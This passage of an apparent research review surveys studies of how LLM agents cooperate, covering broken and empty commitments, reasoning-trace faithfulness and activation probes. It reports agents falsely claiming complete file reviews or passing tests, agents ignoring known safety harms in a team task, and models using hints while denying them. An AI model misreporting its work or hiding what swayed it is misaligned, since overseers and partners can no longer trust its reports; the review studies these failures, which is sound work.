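Some pairs failed without either agent breaking an agreement. In one exchange, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as row then column, and its partner read them as column then row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so neither agent noticed. The partner reported a wall at (1,2), which was (2,1) in the first agent's system. The first agent had also wrongly described (2,1) as clear. They agreed to avoid the open cell and move into the wall, but someone who read only the agreement would see good cooperation.

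The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. A follow-up, *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, October 2026), examines how much agents should tell each other when they can't share everything. It compares messages that give only a proposed action with messages that give probabilities. Suppose Alice's first piece of evidence makes "right" 70% likely to be the correct turn. Bob's evidence lowers this to 55%. Alice holds one more piece, which would lower it to 45%, but its meaning depends on what Bob saw.

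If they exchange probabilities, Alice can work out what Bob saw and correctly switch to "left". If they exchange only actions, both say "right", and Alice never learns that Bob was nearly undecided. A quarter of the time in this example, exchanging only actions leads to a different choice from the one that all the evidence supports.

In the maze task, asking LLMs for probabilities was often no better than asking for moves, because the stated probabilities were unreliable. Correcting the probabilities improved the results consistently. An agent's stated confidence can therefore help a partner, but only if it roughly matches how often the agent is right.

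### Finished tasks that hide poor teamwork

Success rates can also overstate how well agents worked together. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025) puts a chef and an assistant in a simulated kitchen with 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty. The original layouts force the two to work together. The benchmark scores how they ask for help and respond, as well as whether they finish the dish.

*Beyond Task Success*, a 2026 study, adds layouts in which either agent can finish the dish alone. Across three model families, teams with high success rates still repeated work, left requests waiting or unanswered, and needed corrections from a program that checked their moves. Results also depended strongly on which model played which role. Prompting agents to reason about their partner's thoughts improved some measures but did not reliably fix these problems.

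In such a layout, an assistant could agree to fetch an onion and never do it, and the task would still count as a success if the chef fetched one instead. An unanswered request is weaker evidence than a broken promise, because the assistant may never have agreed to the request.

Teamwork also involves several distinct skills. *CoCoBench* (2026) separately scores how agents divide tasks, order steps, avoid interfering with each other and hand over work. Across 897 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, these scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.10 to 0.16). Noisy scoring could also produce correlations this low, but a good score on one skill doesn't guarantee good scores on the others.

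*TeamBench* (2026), which enforces separate roles, found that teams helped when single agents struggled and hurt when single agents did well. In its 40 sessions with people, those who worked with agents often slipped into approving the work quickly. A confident report of finished work is most likely to mislead a partner who approves quickly.

### Working habits and checkable commitments

Khatua and colleagues compared pairs of agents on CooperBench that avoided merge conflicts with pairs that didn't. The conflict rate was 29.4% when an agent sent a plan in its first turn and 51.5% otherwise. Pairs without conflicts sent about two planning messages for every question, while pairs with conflicts sent 1.3. Pairs without conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often (32.6 times compared with 22.5).

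These habits may not cause the better results. Every agent had instructions in its prompt to share its approach early, with exact line ranges, so the pairs that did so may have been better at following instructions. Most of the habits also concern where to edit, so they are better evidence about avoiding conflicts than about building compatible features.

In the runs that passed the tests, agents coordinated in less common ways. They divided the roles and both confirmed the split, assigned each other exact blocks of lines, or settled a disagreement by choosing between fully described options. In each case, a partner could tell exactly what the agreement required.

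A checkable commitment also lets the partner see whether the agent has kept it. A partner in a separate workspace can't check the claim "I added the bypass check." The agent could instead paste the new lines into its message. The average feature changes only 52 lines, so the agent could often paste all of its work. Pasted text may still differ from the file, so a shared copy and a test of the merged code are stronger evidence.

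Software can also enforce an agreement. In Du and colleagues' system, Relic, agents propose working rules after something goes wrong, such as requiring a review and fresh test results for changes to a shared interface. Once the team adopts such a rule, the scaffold assigns the review and can block a merge that lacks it.

The researchers gave the same set of rules to new agents running GPT-5.6 Terra, either as text or with enforcement, to separate the effect of knowing a rule from the effect of having it enforced. The agents' software passed 25.4% of the behaviour tests without any rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% with the rules enforced. The extra benefit of enforcement over text is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 15.6 points. In a second experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 agents developed their own rules and also did better with enforcement, fully meeting 22.2% of groups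 of requirements, compared with 15.0% with text alone.

With Relic, a pair of Claude Opus 4.6 agents also solved 28 of the 47 CooperBench tasks, up from 13 and slightly more than the 26 that one agent solved. Relic's lead in its best-known comparison is less certain because it depends on which tasks are excluded. On the 469 tasks left after an audit, Relic solved 79.1%, against 74.4% for GPT-5.5 with a leader. On the 616 tasks with a Relic result before any exclusions, the scores were 63.0% and 63.5%. Du and colleagues audited the tasks while running their own system, and the exclusions removed 17 of Relic's successes but 42 of the GPT-5.5 team's.

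Part of the gain also comes from the scaffold, because a program in Relic controls which step an agent takes next, including when to review and when to merge. The results show that enforced rules can make a pair of agents more dependable, but they provide little evidence about whether the agents would follow the same rules without enforcement.

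## Logs and transcripts of agents at work

In a benchmark such as CooperBench, researchers choose the task, the team and when work stops. Logs often come from longer, messier jobs. The harness records each tool call as it happens, so a researcher can compare an agent's plan, promise or final report with a record that the agent didn't write. Logs of real sessions also capture problems that no one designed a task to reveal. But a researcher can't rerun a past session with one thing changed, and often has to decide afterwards what the agent should have done.

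### Sorting failures by reading transcripts

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely cited taxonomy of team failures. Six experts read 150 transcripts and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. Three annotators applied the definitions with high agreement (a kappa of 0.88), and an LLM annotator reached 0.77. The full collection contains 1,642 transcripts.

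Reasoning–action mismatch, in which an agent's action doesn't fit its written reasoning, made up 13.2% of the failures, while ignoring another agent's input made up only 1.90%. These are shares of failures, not of runs, so they don't show how often agents act against their reasoning. The mismatch category can also include cases where the written reasoning was wrong, so it is broader than the knowing–doing gap.

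The 1.90% is hard to compare with the much higher 42% of failed CooperBench runs that Khatua and colleagues attributed to this kind of fault. Khatua and colleagues picked one main cause per run from three, while Cemri and colleagues chose among 14 types. The teams of agents also differed. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the 14-type taxonomy came from agents that shared a workspace and an orchestrator (a program that directs the team). Such agents can often look at a partner's work, so they depend less on its messages.

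Cemri and colleagues studied models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are now old. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* updates their taxonomy of failures for agents that serve different people and hold private information. One of its failure types, "delegation without integration", corresponds to their category of ignoring another agent's input and occurs in both settings. Others, such as "undiscovered capability", have no counterpart in the earlier taxonomy.

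Researchers increasingly use models to label logs, and the labels depend on the information the models receive. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three judge models received only a team's final response and the correct answer, and they gave different reasons for the same failures. A final response rarely contains enough evidence to identify why a run failed.

### Promises without the means to keep them

A chatbot that promises a reminder it can't send has made what Tang and colleagues call an empty commitment. It differs from a broken promise because nothing the agent does later could fulfil it. A promise can also be empty because it depends on someone the agent can't instruct, such as when an agent on a team promises that its partner will review a file.

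Each kind of unreliable statement requires different evidence.

| What agent A does | Kind of failure | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to run tests tonight, but can't run after this turn | Empty commitment | A's tools and settings |
| Makes the same promise with a scheduler available, but doesn't call it | Unanchored promise | Tool calls in the same turn |
| Promises to edit only the bottom half, then edits the top | Broken promise | Later tool calls |
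| Reports that it ran the tests, but didn't | Overclaim | Earlier tool calls |

Developers can catch an empty commitment before a partner relies on it, because the agent's settings show that it can't deliver. They can catch a broken promise only after the agent acts or the deadline passes.

Small models also make promises that they could keep but take no action to fulfill. When a scheduler was available, four open-weight models failed to call it for 7.6% of the commitments that needed it, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures exclude replies that first asked for details such as a time.

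When the small models were instructed to call the right tool or admit that they couldn't help, failures fell by 40.6 percentage points where no tool existed, but by only 4.4 points where the models had a scheduler. With a scheduler, refusals also rose by 8.8 points for requests the models could have met. Having the model rewrite replies that a checker had flagged worked better with a scheduler, cutting failures by 12.5 points and raising such refusals by only 0.8 points. However, the model only withdraws its promise of a reminder in the rewritten reply, so the user still doesn't get one.

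The 45.9% failure rate that these models showed without tools is too high an estimate for ordinary conversations. Tang and colleagues wrote just over half of the requests from templates. The failure rate was 26.2% on requests taken from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% on customer-support requests. The researchers also searched two public collections of chatbot conversations and found no suitable requests, because people rarely asked those chatbots to do something at a later time.

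### Reports of finished work

Partners also rely on what an agent says it has done, as in the CooperBench run where an agent trusted a report about a missing bypass check. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested such reports by asking 12 models to review sets of files, such as a payment service's code or a collection of proofs. The files fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A program read the logs and counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to that file had reached the agent.

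The researchers had also planted defects in the files. The table covers 1,140 runs.

| What happened | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files without mentioning it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't disclose that it had skipped files. The prompt had asked agents to explain how they scoped the review, so those that didn't mention skipped files also failed to follow instructions. Agents that admitted to skipping files missed the most defects, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

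These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large, nested sets of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, but they didn't test this.

Six of the models also did the reviews under an instruction to delegate to subagents (helper agents that they start themselves) and under an instruction not to. Delegation increased the share of runs in which the agents together opened every file. But 83–100% of the delegated reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. This doesn't establish that delegation makes agents less honest, because the reviews that stay incomplete with helpers may be harder, and a main agent may not know that a subagent skipped a file. If it doesn't know, its false report comes from trusting the subagent's account without checking it.

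Similar claims appear in ordinary work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only searches through test files. Another said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but it had only inspected existing records.

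A human coder found no supporting action for 63 of 99 claims. The sample contained only claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so this is not the error rate for all reports. A model that judged the same claims accepted 66 and agreed poorly with the human coder (kappa of 0.185). In most disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the human rejected. An evaluator who uses one model to audit another's log may therefore miss many false claims.

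The study's headline result, that a report mentions only about one action in eleven, is less worrying. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover at most 6.8% of a 59-action log. The result mainly reflects how short the reports are. A short report can be accurate, and a partner often needs only the few facts that affect its own work.

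### Stated plans and friendly words

In the same sessions, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code afterwards when the agent had strayed further from its plan, so many of these departures may have been sensible.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether an agent that abandons its plan later writes a report that sounds as if it had followed it. They converted the plan, log and report into sequences of action types, such as "read" and "write", and calculated

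repair = share of the report that matches the plan − share that matches the log

Both matches have to be in order. The repair score rose as the agent's actions departed further from its plan (correlation 0.55), which they interpret as reports drifting back towards abandoned plans.

However, part of the correlation follows from the formula. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains the entire plan, so anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log. The score can therefore be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, whatever the report contains. Researchers could measure this effect by swapping in reports from unrelated sessions and recalculating the correlation.

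Agents that state plans more often tend to succeed more. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for habits that each model shows across different tasks. They collected 345,667 published logs and analysed a sample of 27,803 from 80 models. They started with 318 features of the models' actions and wording, kept the 79 that were stable and distinguished between models, and grouped these into six traits.

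Planfulness, a trait that measures how regularly a model says what it will do next, had a correlation of 0.38 with task success. Newer models are also more planful, though, and they may succeed for other reasons. The measure doesn't track whether a model follows the plans it states.

Another trait, which the researchers call "responsible", is whether a model writes as if it were working with the reader, using words such as "we", "please" and "thanks". Models that wrote this way were less successful (−0.31), perhaps because they also tended to be older. The trait had no significant correlation with the models' self-rated agreeableness, which fits the weak results from questionnaires. Zhao and colleagues excluded logs with more than one agent, so their study can't show whether models that write this way treat a partner better. Their results do give evaluators reason not to take a friendly tone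 as a sign of good work.

### When no agent checks the whole system

A team can fail even if every agent does its assigned part and reports it accurately. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

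The program could not meet both its safety target and its cost target. The test set contained 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. To reach the 95% safety target, the program had to treat at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, so the average was at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how far to put safety ahead of cost.

In the basic team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a coder. The coders couldn't message each other. The table shows the increase over this team, in percentage points, in the share of sepsis cases the programs caught under other arrangements.

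| | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with lead and safety document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +54.2 | +78.9 | +84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +15.9 | +23.1 | +29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | −2.8 | +37.6 | +36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +15.9 | +19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | +6.3 | −0.6 | +10.9 |

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for people doing less about a problem when others could also deal with it. They used a model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the complete program, seen it miss patients who needed treatment, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in the basic team than with a single agent. Some agents that saw the harm ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone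 else.

Across all five models, the share of cases caught was 24.1 points higher for single agents than for basic teams. Controlling for the three behaviours in a regression reduced the difference to 3.9 points. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours, so the link between the behaviours and the difference is only an association. The model that labelled the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, although it had to support every positive label with a quotation.

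An agent that leaves a known problem to its partner shows a knowing–doing gap, but this can explain only some of the failures. Averaged across models, an agent saw harmful results in 27% of the basic teams' runs. In many of the other runs, the agents may never have learned that the program was unsafe, because none of them had run the whole program.

This helps explain why group chat was unreliable. Chat lets an agent raise a problem, but it doesn't make any agent responsible for looking for one. With Mythos Preview, chat restored most of the testing and fixing, and the programs caught nearly as many cases as a single agent's, but with Opus 4.6 it didn't help. Having agents review each other's parts didn't reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

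The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. In another version, every coder was told that it was responsible for safety and should fix problems in any part. That version did not close the gap, which suggests that naming one agent matters more than reminding all of them. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, barely affected testing. It seems to have made the coders more cautious within their own parts, so it complemented the lead.

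The evidence is weaker outside this task. When agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap. A lead alone raised the safety score by 1.5 points, and a lead with a document by 8.5, compared with 12.4 for a single agent. The researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had found teams to be less safe, and they tested only Claude models.

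### Large teams that succeeded

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a team of about 10,000 agents solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations describing fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when the starting flow and the outside force are both smooth. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the work cost millions of dollars.

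People and software outside the team organised much of this work. OpenAI's staff asked some groups to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Agents could communicate only within their group. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on in new prompts, including to the group that found the proof.

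The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or very roughly 270 each. OpenAI does not explain how agents within a group divided the work, how often they duplicated each other's efforts or whether they did what they told each other they would. The agents could therefore have succeeded even if they often broke promises and ignored messages.

GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, and verifying it. If an agent had falsely reported that a step was proved, this final check would have failed. Most joint work has no equivalent check. A test suite covers only the cases someone thought to include, and the sepsis program could run without errors and still miss patients.

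Failed attempts also do less harm in a search for a proof than in work on a shared program. If 100 groups each had an independent 3% chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 95%. If a program needs eight parts and each independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all eight work is 43%. The 10,000 agents exchanged results, so their attempts weren't fully independent, but they could abandon a failed line of work without spoiling the final proof.

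Large coding projects are closer to the sepsis task because the parts have to fit together. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how hundreds of agents run by the software company Cursor wrote over a million lines of code for a single project. According to Fortune (2026), the agents were split into planners, workers and judges to build a web browser.

Cursor's first design had no such hierarchy, and its agents spent too much effort on coordination, according to ZenML, a software company that summarised the project. In the later design, planners create the tasks, each worker completes its own without coordinating with the others, and a judge agent then decides whether another cycle is needed. The team succeeded partly because most of its agents no longer had to cooperate directly.

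Like the coders in the basic sepsis team, Cursor's workers had narrow tasks and no contact with each other. This arrangement avoids many broken agreements between workers, but it leaves the planners and the judge to notice problems that appear only when the parts run together.

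## Evidence from reasoning traces and internal activations

A log can show that an agent wrote the right sentence and then took the wrong action, but not whether the sentence influenced the action. Likewise, o3's private bargaining language and private plans to break an announcement explain behaviour only if that text influenced the agents' choices. Researchers can investigate this by cutting short or rewriting the reasoning trace, or by examining the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for every token the model reads or writes.

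### Splitting a bad move into two parts

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b navigate a 9×9 grid drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, wrote its reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 of these decisions. For comparison, they also forced the model to choose a move before reasoning.

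They trained probes to read the model's position, and whether it had the key and the door was open, from its activations. Together the probes give a probability for each possible state, which serves as the model's decoded belief. To estimate what the model wanted, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to the values that would best explain them:

probability of move *a* = exp(*g*ₐ) / Σ exp(*g*ⱼ), summed over the four moves *j*

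Here *g*ₐ is the value of the state that move *a* leads to.

The loss from a bad move can be split, using the belief and the values, into a part due to choosing poorly given the belief and a part due to not knowing the position. In an invented example from the paper, the agent might be in any of nine positions. It moves right, which is worth 2.47 on average. Moving up would be worth 3.95, the most any single move offers, so the poor choice loses 1.48. If the agent knew its position and could pick the best move for it, it would get 5.34 on average, so not knowing the position loses another 1.39.

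regret = (3.95 − 2.47) + (5.34 − 3.95) = 1.48 + 1.39 = 2.87

The belief–action gap of 1.48 is the value the agent loses by not taking the best move given its own belief. The 1.39 is the loss due to uncertainty, which an agent with that belief would incur even if it chose the best move.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Cost of uncertainty | 0.214 | 0.314 |
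| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Position decoded exactly | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position decoded to within one cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Moves that the inferred values predict | 29.2% | 45.2% |

The last three rows cover states the researchers kept out of training. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

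The model may still have access to its exact position after reasoning, even though the probe recovers it less precisely. The position is in the prompt, which the model can attend to at any time. After reasoning, the probe reads only the last three tokens of the trace, and these don't need to encode the position once the model has chosen a move.

The gap depends on the inferred values, which predicted only 45.2% of moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. If the inferred values are wrong, the calculation can count a move that fit the model's actual values as a failure to act on its belief. When the state is certain, the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities under the inferred values, that of the most likely move and that of the move the model took. A gap of 0.467 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.6, and 0.268 to about 1.3. The gap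 could therefore have shrunk because the inferred values fit the model's moves better after reasoning, even if the model was no better at acting on its beliefs.

In a separate grid with four rooms, the same method predicted the optimal moves 96.0% of the time but the model's own moves only 45.4% of the time. The model's moves are harder to predict whatever its activations contain, because a model can choose differently each time it visits the same state, while the optimal move depends only on the state. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that the model had the information for the best move and ignored it.

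Three failures don't depend on the inferred values. In each, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly answered a separate question about whether that direction was blocked. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the question may have prompted the model to recall a fact it hadn't used when it moved.

### When the choice settles

To find out when the model settled on a move, Okcu and colleagues cut its reasoning traces at up to 80 points per decision and forced a move at each. The probability of its eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing 49% of the way through. Written statements of the choice, such as "so I should go up," seemed to explain it but nearly always came after the preference had settled, with a median lag of 523 tokens.

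The researchers also asked the model about nearby walls, the key and the door at many points in 46 traces. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with an answer changing from right to wrong or the reverse. In 66 of the 161 switches from an optimal move to a worse one, the model answered every question correctly. But it could have known where these things were and still planned a bad route, so these switches are not clear cases of a knowing–doing gap.

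Whether a trace contributes to the answer seems to depend on how hard the task is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from unfinished traces, and compared the probes with another model that read the same text. On fairly easy questions, which mostly test recall, the probes could predict the answer long before the other model could. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the other model improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1 was working out the answer as it wrote. The contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker for GPT-OSS.

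On the easy questions, stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy, so most of the remaining text had little effect on the answer. A coding agent could similarly settle on changing its partner's lines and then write a long argument for leaving them alone.

Text in a trace can still change an action. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence telling the model to double-check and naming its second choice as the correct move. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it switched to the inserted move every time. At 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. The researchers made the model answer immediately after the insertion, so it had no chance to notice the error. The double-check sentence also named a move, whereas an agent given only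 a principle such as "teammates should not overwrite each other's work" must work out what to do.

Editing the activations directly had much less effect. Pushing them towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of equal size. Replacing the activations of the last 12 tokens with those from a different decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

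### What a trace leaves out

Another way to test a trace is to check whether it mentions something known to have swayed the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the usual method. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A." If the model switches to A and its trace doesn't mention the hint, they call the trace unfaithful.

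Turpin and colleagues (2023) used this method and concluded that traces are systematically unfaithful. Chen and colleagues (2025) applied it to reasoning models and also found omissions, though they considered traces useful for monitoring. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model used a hint but denied seeing one.

A partner usually sees even less than the researcher, because it receives the agent's messages but not its trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint swayed one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its trace but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Evaluators of closed models often can't see the full trace either, because many developers release only a summary.

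Zaman and Srivastava object that a trace can be incomplete without being false. They took traces that had failed the hint test from three small models and replaced each with an ellipsis. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so the traces had contributed to the answers even though they left out the hint.

When Gemma 3 4B was given the professor hint and sampled 16 times per question, the chance that at least one trace mentioned the hint was close to 90%. If each trace independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time, but someone who read a single trace would usually see no mention of it. For hints hidden in metadata or formatting, extra samples made little difference.

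In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concludes that traces might contain enough information for developers to monitor models. METR suggests thinking of a trace as a scratchpad for tasks that need planning or memory, not as an account of everything the model did. This fits the results from *Reasoning Theater*, where traces followed the model's progress best on hard questions. A promise to a teammate is usually easy to write, so the trace behind it may be less informative than the trace behind a difficult merge.

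A trace can also contain the right conclusion without leading to the right action. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) gave reasoning models questions missing a fact needed to answer them. Most models wrote early in their traces that the question might have no solution, but they seldom declined to answer. This is close to a knowing–doing gap, although the traces expressed a suspicion rather than a firm conclusion.

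### Needing a tool and calling it

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, looked for the gap in activations. They asked four small models each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a model on that question if any of its ten answers was wrong. They then offered the models a calculator for arithmetic problems or a search tool for factual questions. The models called a tool they didn't need, or failed to call one they needed, in 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of factual questions.

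The researchers trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Each probe finds a direction in activation space that separates "yes" cases from "no" cases. The two directions partly agreed in some middle layers, but they were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last token, which determine what the model writes next. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In a separate test of Llama 3.1 70B, the final cosines were −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions.

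Cheng and colleagues also traced individual errors in two of the models. In most of these errors, the first probe correctly identified whether the model needed a tool, but the model acted otherwise. They conclude that the main problem is turning recognition into action.

The right angle between the two probes' directions is weaker evidence than it appears, because it partly follows from the model's behaviour. Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator for 25% of the problems that required it and 31% of those that didn't. Since its calls were almost unrelated to whether a problem required the calculator, we should expect probes trained to predict the two to find unrelated directions. The probe for necessity may also detect something simpler than the model's recognition that it needs the calculator, such as the length of a sum, since longer sums tend to be harder. The researchers acknowledge that this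 probe provides only correlational evidence.

When asked directly whether a tool was necessary, the four models gave answers that matched actual need poorly, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.23 on arithmetic. Three of them still acted as they had said in over 94% of arithmetic problems, even though their answers were often wrong. Asking first also changed whether the models called the calculator in 18–49% of problems, so a question meant to measure an agent's knowledge can alter its behaviour.

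A program can use the decoded information even if the model doesn't. Cheng and colleagues used a program to force or block tool calls according to the necessity probe, which cut Qwen3-8B's mismatches on new arithmetic problems from 41.6% to 9.4%.

### A clinical gap of 53 points

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a larger gap. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, of which physicians had judged 144 to contain a hazard. The model flagged 65 of these, or 45.1%. A probe trained on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The researchers subtract one figure from the other and describe the 53-point difference as a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

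The probe's AUROC and the model's detection rate measure different things. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The detection rate is the share of hazards that the model flags, which depends on its threshold for raising an alarm. A system with an AUROC of 98% could still miss most hazards if its threshold were too high. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of all cases correctly, and the model 70%.

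Part of that difference comes from scoring. The scoring program searched the model's answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" but missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined version raised the model's measured detection rate from 45.1% to 72.9%.

The probe could also have relied on the source of each case instead of the hazard itself. Physicians wrote half of the cases, and 66% of these contained hazards. The other half came from real patient messages, and only 6% of these contained hazards. A probe that detected only the source would have an AUROC of about 83%. The actual probe already reached 96.4% at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so it may have relied heavily on wording. Training and testing it on the physicians' cases alone would prevent it from using the source as a clue.

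Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of editing the model's internals to correct its errors, though one of the four used a different model. The most successful fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards and undid 4 of 65 correct detections. The low success rate doesn't show that the model didn't use the information the probe found, since the edits may have been too crude to change that information.

### Inside a Prisoner's Dilemma

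The grid, tool and clinical tasks don't involve a partner. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) uses a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which comes closer to testing cooperation. When models had to choose without reasoning, Llama 3 70B and two Qwen 2.5 models cooperated with copies of themselves in every round, while Llama 3 8B nearly always defected.

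The researchers used the logit lens to estimate how likely the 8B model was to cooperate or defect at each of its 32 layers. Defection was more likely through the first 24 layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95% near the end, before the final layer reduced it to 39%. By adjusting the activations along one direction, the researchers could shift the model smoothly from certain defection to almost certain cooperation.

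When neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated less consistently and the late swing in the 8B model disappeared. The words, not the payoffs, apparently triggered much of the cooperation. An agent can therefore take the cooperative action for reasons unrelated to anything it could say about its partner. Researchers who use those labels may overestimate how well a model's understanding guides its play.

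A probe also identified the partner's past behaviour perfectly at every layer, but the distinction was easy because the partner made the same move throughout each test prompt. The study doesn't establish that the model tracked a partner whose behaviour varied, or that it used the history to choose its own move.

### A test with two agents

The same methods could test a promise or prediction in the common-interest version of the shared settings file, where agents A and B each earn 3 points if they succeed. Researchers would control B with a program and vary the evidence A receives about which half B will edit. A would reason, send B a message and then make its edit.

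1. *Decode the prediction.* A probe reads from A's activations, just before the edit, which half A expects B to take. The test episodes use new wording, and B's choice is unrelated to names, order or length, so that the probe can't rely on such clues.
2. *Split the loss.* The actual payoffs replace the inferred values, which were the weakest part of the grid study. Suppose the probe gives an 80% chance that B will edit the top half. Editing the bottom half is then worth 2.4 points and editing the top 0.6. If A edits the top, the belief–action gap is 1.8 points and the cost of uncertainty is 0.6.
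3. *Change the prediction.* The researchers reverse the prediction in A's trace, and in other runs edit the matching activations, then let A continue reasoning. Because the right response to "B will edit the top" is to edit the bottom, an agent that only copies the last half it read about will give itself away.
4. *Remove the promise.* In some runs, the researchers delete A's promise from its context but still deliver it to B. If A keeps its word just as often, the promise probably wasn't guiding the edit.

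Using the actual payoffs assumes that A wants the points. To check this, the researchers could change the payoffs and see whether A's choices change with them. For comparison, they would also need to know how often A fails when it works alone.

If the third step gives a null result, the researchers should reverse the prediction in a separate copy of the episode and ask A which half B will edit. If A's answer reverses but its edit stays the same, the intervention changed what A says about B but not what A does. If neither reverses, the intervention was too weak to test the question.

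## How evaluators should weigh words against acts

Most evaluators cannot read a model's activations or rewrite its trace, so they must use a transcript and a finished product to make decisions such as whether to let an agent work on shared code. If the transcript correctly describes what cooperation requires, they have to decide how much credit to give that description. Some researchers would give it none and count only acts. Others treat it as a sign of an ability that a poor set-up may have hidden. A third group wants to measure how well words and acts agree, and to train models so that they do.

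### Counting only acts

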